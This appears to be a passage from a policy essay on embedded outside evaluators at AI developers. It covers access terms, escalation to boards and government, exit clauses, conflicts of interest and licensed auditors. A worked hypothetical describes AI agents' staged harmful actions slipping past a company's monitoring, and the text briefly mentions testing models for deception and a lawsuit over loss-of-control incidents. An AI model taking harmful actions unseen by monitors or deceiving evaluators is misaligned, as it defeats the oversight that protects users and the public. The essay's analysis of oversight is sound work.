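OpenAI's agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi notes that none of the assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mikita Balesni, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, recalled outside assessors haggling over small improvements in access during his last week there. He had asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all after Altman's public promise.

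OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It and Transluce have already agreed that they intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027. The current projects are still useful, the evaluators are capable, and no law forced OpenAI to host them. Apollo and Transluce can also publish the limits on their access, so readers can judge how much the results are worth.

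The rule on conversations with staff matters most to an objector. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts the Apollo team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

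The confirmation rule is reasonable because an employee may be mistaken or repeat a rumour. The approved list is harder to justify, because an employee who thinks managers are hiding a problem would have to let the company know before discussing it with the people best placed to check. After the dismissals in October, few employees are likely to try. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, but they would first need to know whom to ask for.

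### What Charnock and colleagues propose

Charnock and colleagues want developers and evaluators to settle the terms before an assessment starts. Evaluators would get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. A developer would have to grant requests for further information unless it gave the evaluator a specific reason for refusing. The evaluators would work at the developer continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months.

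They would keep editorial control over these reports, and the developer could redact sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, as under SecureBio's rules. The developer would also have to publish a response with a timetable for the recommendations it accepted and reasons for declining the others, which would make it harder to ignore the evaluators.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers adopt two levels of escalation now. Evaluators would first take serious findings to a senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. If that person's response was inadequate, the evaluators could turn to the board or another oversight body. Charnock and colleagues also propose escalation to a government body in exceptional cases, but they expect this to be difficult while embedded assessments remain voluntary.

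### A disputed finding moves up

Suppose a team embedded at a developer stages harmful actions by AI agents and finds that the company's monitoring misses a fifth of them. The company has publicly called its monitoring reliable. Fixing it properly would require pausing a large training run for two weeks. The engineers think the missed actions are minor and want to wait until the run ends in three months.

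The evaluators ask for old activity logs to find out whether agents have done the same things outside the tests. Under the proposal by Charnock and colleagues, the developer needs a specific reason to refuse, and here it cites customer data in the logs. Without the logs, the evaluators can't show that the weakness has already mattered, and the engineers can call it hypothetical. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI offers a partial remedy, since Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

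The finding then goes to the senior safety employee, who may agree with the evaluators but have no authority to pause the run. The employee promises to repair the weakness after three months. The company has accepted the recommendation, but the weakness remains while the run continues, so it's unclear whether the concern counts as unresolved. Charnock and colleagues call the criteria for escalation an important question but don't answer it. An agreement could require, for example, that any serious weakness still open after 14 days go to the board.

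A team on a short contract may not be there to object when the promised date passes. Transluce's pilot, if it starts on schedule, will end around the middle of January. A continuous assessment would let evaluators test the repair themselves.

If the evaluators do reach the board, its members may know little about monitoring and ask management whether the evaluators are right. This happened to Labenz in 2022, when the OpenAI director he had approached asked the company for an answer. OpenAI's new terms are better in this respect, because its board's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings and Transluce can contact the committee directly. Disputes about access, redactions and other conditions go through OpenAI's point of contact and its executives before they reach the committee. Transluce doesn't describe a separate procedure for a disagreement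 over whether OpenAI should stop doing something dangerous.

The board might also understand the finding and decide to continue. Escalation lets evaluators present their concerns to people with more authority, who can still disagree.

A government body might be able to overrule the company, but only if the law gives it that power. Charnock and colleagues want the agreement to specify the body, the threshold for contacting it and the information that must stay redacted. Otherwise the evaluators may spend weeks arguing about whether they are allowed to send the report. Charnock and colleagues would also preserve each individual evaluator's right to report serious concerns to the authorities, with protection against retaliation by the developer or the evaluation organisation.

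Anthropic has circulated two different proposals for what government should do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require outside testing and evaluators inside leading developers, and would let the government block risky training. An official who agreed with the evaluators could perhaps stop a training run. A confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress, which leaked in October, was weaker. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evidence that a monitor misses a fifth of staged actions probably wouldn't meet that standard.

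### The exit clause

The evaluators in this example could still tell the public in their next quarterly report, unless their agreement contains an exit clause. Charnock and colleagues describe a version of this clause that lets the developer block publication of the findings but requires it to let the evaluators disclose the purpose and dates of their work. Readers would learn that outsiders had examined the company's monitoring, and might well assume that it had passed.

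The clause could persuade a nervous developer to give evaluators access, and a finding can be useful even if nobody publishes it. Anthropic didn't need public pressure to fix the bug that METR found. But the clause could also weaken reports even if the developer never invokes it, because evaluators who know that the company can suppress a whole report have a reason to soften its most critical paragraph so that the rest can be published.

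Charnock and colleagues list the exit clause as an option, but elsewhere they call for guarantees that developers can't block findings. Such guarantees are better for any lasting arrangement. An exit clause might be tolerable in a first pilot if the evaluators could at least announce that the developer had used it.

A narrower restriction can have the same effect. Transluce can't publish results about OpenAI's internal-only models, although it will have access to at least one. If that model turned out to be the most deceptive one it tested, the committee would learn this but the public wouldn't.

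### How closeness can weaken an evaluator

Evaluators who work beside a developer's staff learn why a fix is difficult and who will have to work late to make it. This makes their advice more practical, but it can also make them too lenient. They may also hope to work for the company one day, and they need it to keep giving them access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that "evaluators have this very privileged access", but they know that "it comes at a cost".

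Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators between reviews so that they don't grow too close to one company. But the replacement has to learn the developer's systems from the beginning, and METR needed detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems to find at least one flaw. Few organisations have enough qualified people to rotate. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluators' coworkers who aren't embedded could periodically review the findings instead. Anthropic's security rules would complicate this, because even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

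A cooling-off period makes evaluators wait before taking certain jobs. In the United States, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. A similar rule would weaken an evaluator's incentive to please a developer that might later hire them. A ban on joining the developer's competitors is instead meant to protect the developer's secrets. Developers have much more reason to want that ban, so evaluators would have to insist on one that covers the developer itself. Either ban would keep evaluators out of some of the best jobs in their field for a year, which could discourage good people from doing the work.

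A less demanding option is to disclose conflicts of interest. American audit firms must describe in writing, every year, any relationship that might reasonably bear on their independence. Charnock and colleagues think disclosing conflicts and managing them proportionately are especially important in AI, because so few experts have no connection to a leading developer. But readers can't tell from a disclosure whether the conflict affected the evaluation. When METR disclosed that one of its evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic, readers had reason to be careful but no way to know which statements to doubt.

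These remedies also deal mostly with individuals. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. A possible sale gives every owner of an evaluation company a reason to stay on good terms with the potential buyer, and rotating the staff wouldn't change that. Goodfire's refusal is some evidence that it values its independence.

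Rotation, cooling-off periods and disclosure also don't reduce an organisation's dependence on access. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators placing examiners inside the largest banks. It admits that the comparison is imperfect, and one difference is that a bank can't turn its examiners away.

### Developers' objections

Developers worry most about secrecy. Embedded evaluators may overhear conversations or see systems unrelated to their work, and redaction can't remove the know-how they pick up. One of Reuters' sources said the companies had discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Thieves can also target evaluation organisations. In 2026 attackers stole a METR key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they got nothing sensitive.

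The theft is a better argument for embedding evaluators than for excluding them, because people who work on the developer's own computers, in its offices, don't need to keep copies of sensitive data elsewhere. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators under a strict cooling-off period could in some respects be less of a risk than employees, who may be able to move directly to a competitor. Having an employee watch the evaluators all day would also protect secrets, but it would discourage staff from speaking frankly.

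Developers may also fear that evaluators' notes will end up in court. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that invites evaluators could therefore create evidence against itself that a competitor without evaluators would not have. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over what the state called a loss of control, citing 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

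An agreement can reduce this risk with a clause on court orders like the one in OpenAI's researcher terms. Such a clause protects trade secrets better than it protects the company from blame. That is reasonable, because a developer that misled the public shouldn't expect confidentiality to shield it from the consequences if an evaluator finds out. The complaint about unequal treatment is stronger, and a law requiring every large developer to accept evaluators would address it.

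The third objection is delay. Developers have to vet evaluators, supply equipment and take engineers away from other work. Unannounced visits could force them to pause or modify a training run. But much of the preparation resembles hiring an employee, and evaluators can test saved copies of a model while its training continues. OpenAI has said that the Hugging Face incident slowed its model development and was very costly. If a few weeks of outside testing prevented one such incident, the developer would probably save time.

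### Professional auditors and verification organisations

Other proposals would give evaluators authority that doesn't come from the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a profession of accredited auditors, who would examine a company's security, governance and internal use of AI as well as its models. Each report would carry one of four assurance levels. The lowest level matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company at the highest level, but nobody yet knows how to do this.

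A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would oversee the profession and could revoke accreditation. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American listed companies. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods would apply to people moving between developers and auditors in either direction. Boards, and sometimes regulators, would receive the full report.

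An independent verification organisation would be a licensed body with a narrower job: checking whether an AI system meets set requirements for a particular use. Kalkar and colleagues want these organisations to examine hospitals, employers and other users of AI as well as the developers. In their example, a model drafts emails and screens job applicants, and only the screening might need independent verification. They also worry that embedding evaluators inside the leading developers will make it normal to assess AI on those companies' terms.

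They don't think a verification organisation should decide for itself which risks call for regulation. This position answers a fair worry about unelected experts imposing their own values, but it also limits what an evaluator who objects can do. If a hiring tool met every requirement but treated applicants in a way the evaluator found cruel, the evaluator could record the tool's limitations but would have no grounds to fail it. An embedded evaluator with editorial control would have more freedom to publish the criticism.

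Lawmakers have begun to create these organisations, mostly without requiring developers to use them. California's new law creates an official designation but doesn't require developers to obtain an evaluation. Connecticut has a pilot programme for up to five organisations, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence. Illinois will require audits from 2028. The FRONTIER AI Act, as introduced in Congress in July 2026, would go furthest. Organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce would assess large developers every six months to verify that they were reducing catastrophic risks.

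Some critics of private evaluators think licensing won't be enough. They point to conflicts of interest in accounting and want governments to regulate developers directly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. A government inspector wouldn't need an invitation and could have the power to order fixes. But governments would have to hire from the same small group of experts as everyone else, and an inspector would still need a route to someone with authority if a superior ignored a finding.
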